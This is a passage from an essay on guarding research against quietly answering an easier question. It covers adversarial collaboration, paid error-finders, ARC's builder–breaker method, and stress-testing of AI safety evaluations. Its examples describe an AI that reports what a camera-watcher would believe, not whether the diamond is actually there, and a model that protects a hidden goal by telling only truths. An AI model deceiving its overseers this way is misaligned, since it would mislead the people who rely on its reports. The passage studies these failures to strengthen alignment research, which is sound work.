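Kahneman had spent his career studying how people answer an easier question than the one asked, and his paper had passed peer review. The mismatch was noticed only after someone using a different measure got a different answer and both sides wanted to know why. No such conflict will arise if nobody else is studying the substitute problem in another way.

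Adversarial collaborations can also fail to change people's minds. In a 2024 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

A cheaper option is to pay somebody to look for faults. In 2020 Nicholas Coles and colleagues gave five scientists $200 each to examine a draft paper and its materials, and promised $100 to charity for each critical problem they found. A neutral arbiter accepted 18 problems as critical. ERROR, a programme started at the University of Bern, pays people to check published papers, and pays more for more serious mistakes. Neither project compared paid critics with ordinary reviewers, so we don't know how much paying critics helps. Critics also look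 for the problems that earn a bonus, so if the list of critical problems covers only code and statistics, nobody will be paid for checking whether the paper answers its own question.

### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a method that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. A *builder* proposes a way to train an AI system. A *breaker* then describes a possible situation in which a system trained that way would still go wrong. The breaker does not have to show that the situation is likely, only that nothing rules it out. The builder changes or abandons the proposal, and the two repeat the process.

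In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. Thieves might fool the camera, so the owners want the system to tell them whether the diamond is really there. The builder suggests training it to answer questions in cases where people can check the answer. The breaker replies that it might learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. This would give the right answer in every training case but the wrong one if thieves put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens.

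In this method, each objection must describe a case where the target goes wrong, which here means the diamond is stolen and the owners are reassured. Neither player can win by arguing over whether accuracy is 81% or higher. If the classifier team used the method, the builder would propose a probe trained on instructed lies, and the breaker would quickly respond by describing a model that protects its hidden goal by saying only true things.

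ARC also opened the method to outsiders. In early 2022 it offered prizes for proposals on this problem, received 197, and paid out $274,000 in 32 main prizes and 24 smaller ones. The problem was therefore clear enough for outsiders to work on, but we can't tell from the contest whether the method keeps researchers from drifting to an easier problem, because ARC was not testing that and had no comparison group.

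The method also has drawbacks. A breaker who only has to describe a possible failure can defeat proposals that would work well in practice, and a team that never runs an experiment can't learn from unexpected results. The same people often make the proposals and try to break them, so a weakness that none of them can imagine will go unnoticed. The breaker's story must also be about the original problem. If the team already thinks of the problem as sorting statements, its breaker will instead describe a statement that the probe would sort wrongly.

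In January 2024 Evan Hubinger announced that Anthropic had a separate alignment stress-testing team, whose job is to find ways the company's safety methods and evaluations could fail. In 2025 the company also had METR, an outside research organisation, review a report arguing that its models posed little risk of sabotage. METR accepted the overall conclusion but not every argument for it, which is useful because it separates the conclusion from its support. These accounts come from people who believe in the practice, and nobody has published a count of how often such reviews find that a project had changed its question.

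Critics who arrive late may also get caveats instead of changes, as the AI reviewer did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

### A routine for a research team

No one has tested the following routine as a whole. Its steps take little effort, and each is meant to address a weakness found in the experiments or comparisons.

1. **Write down the question and the missing steps at the start.** On the first day, the team writes what it wants to know, without mentioning any method, and lists the bridging assumptions that would connect its planned experiment to that question. It adds a result that would make it give up the experiment. *Support: good for needing a record, weak for the effect of writing one.* People misremember their earlier views, and outsiders who compared plans with papers could find changes only because a plan existed. But authors who preregister a plan often depart from it without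 saying so.

2. **Reread the note at fixed dates.** Every month, and again before drafting the paper, the team compares its current question with the first version, not with last month's, and writes down any difference. If it decides to change the target, it says so and why. *Support: indirect.* In the choice-blindness experiments, people picked out switched photographs much better once they knew what to look for. Nobody has tested whether rereading a research question works the same way.

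3. **Have an outsider restate the question from the draft.** The team removes the title, abstract and introduction, because an outsider who reads "hidden goals" there will simply repeat it. She should understand the method but not have heard about the project. She reads what the team did and found, and writes down the question it answers. The team then compares her version with its first-day note. *Support: indirect, and untested in this form.* People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, sincere dissenters outperform assigned ones, and reviewers rate registered reports as more rigorous.

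How much the outsider's answer is worth depends on two rates that nobody has measured. Suppose, as before, that 30% of projects have swapped their problem. Suppose also that the outsider's version fails to match the note for 70% of the swapped projects and for 10% of the others, perhaps because the paper is badly written. Then

P(swapped, given a mismatch) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 75%,

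P(swapped, given a match) = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.72 ≈ 13%.

With similar guesses, a researcher's own sincere "no" lowered the chance of a swap only from 30% to 27%. The outsider would do much better, but only if she catches 70% of swaps, and one trained in the same methods might catch far fewer.

Researchers could approximate these rates fairly easily, because journals that publish registered reports have the accepted question on file. They could give outsiders the method and results from a few hundred finished papers, ask them to say what question each paper answers, and have judges compare the answers with the questions on file. To measure how many real swaps the outsiders catch, the researchers would need to replace the method in some papers with one that answers an easier question, so that the right verdict is known in advance.
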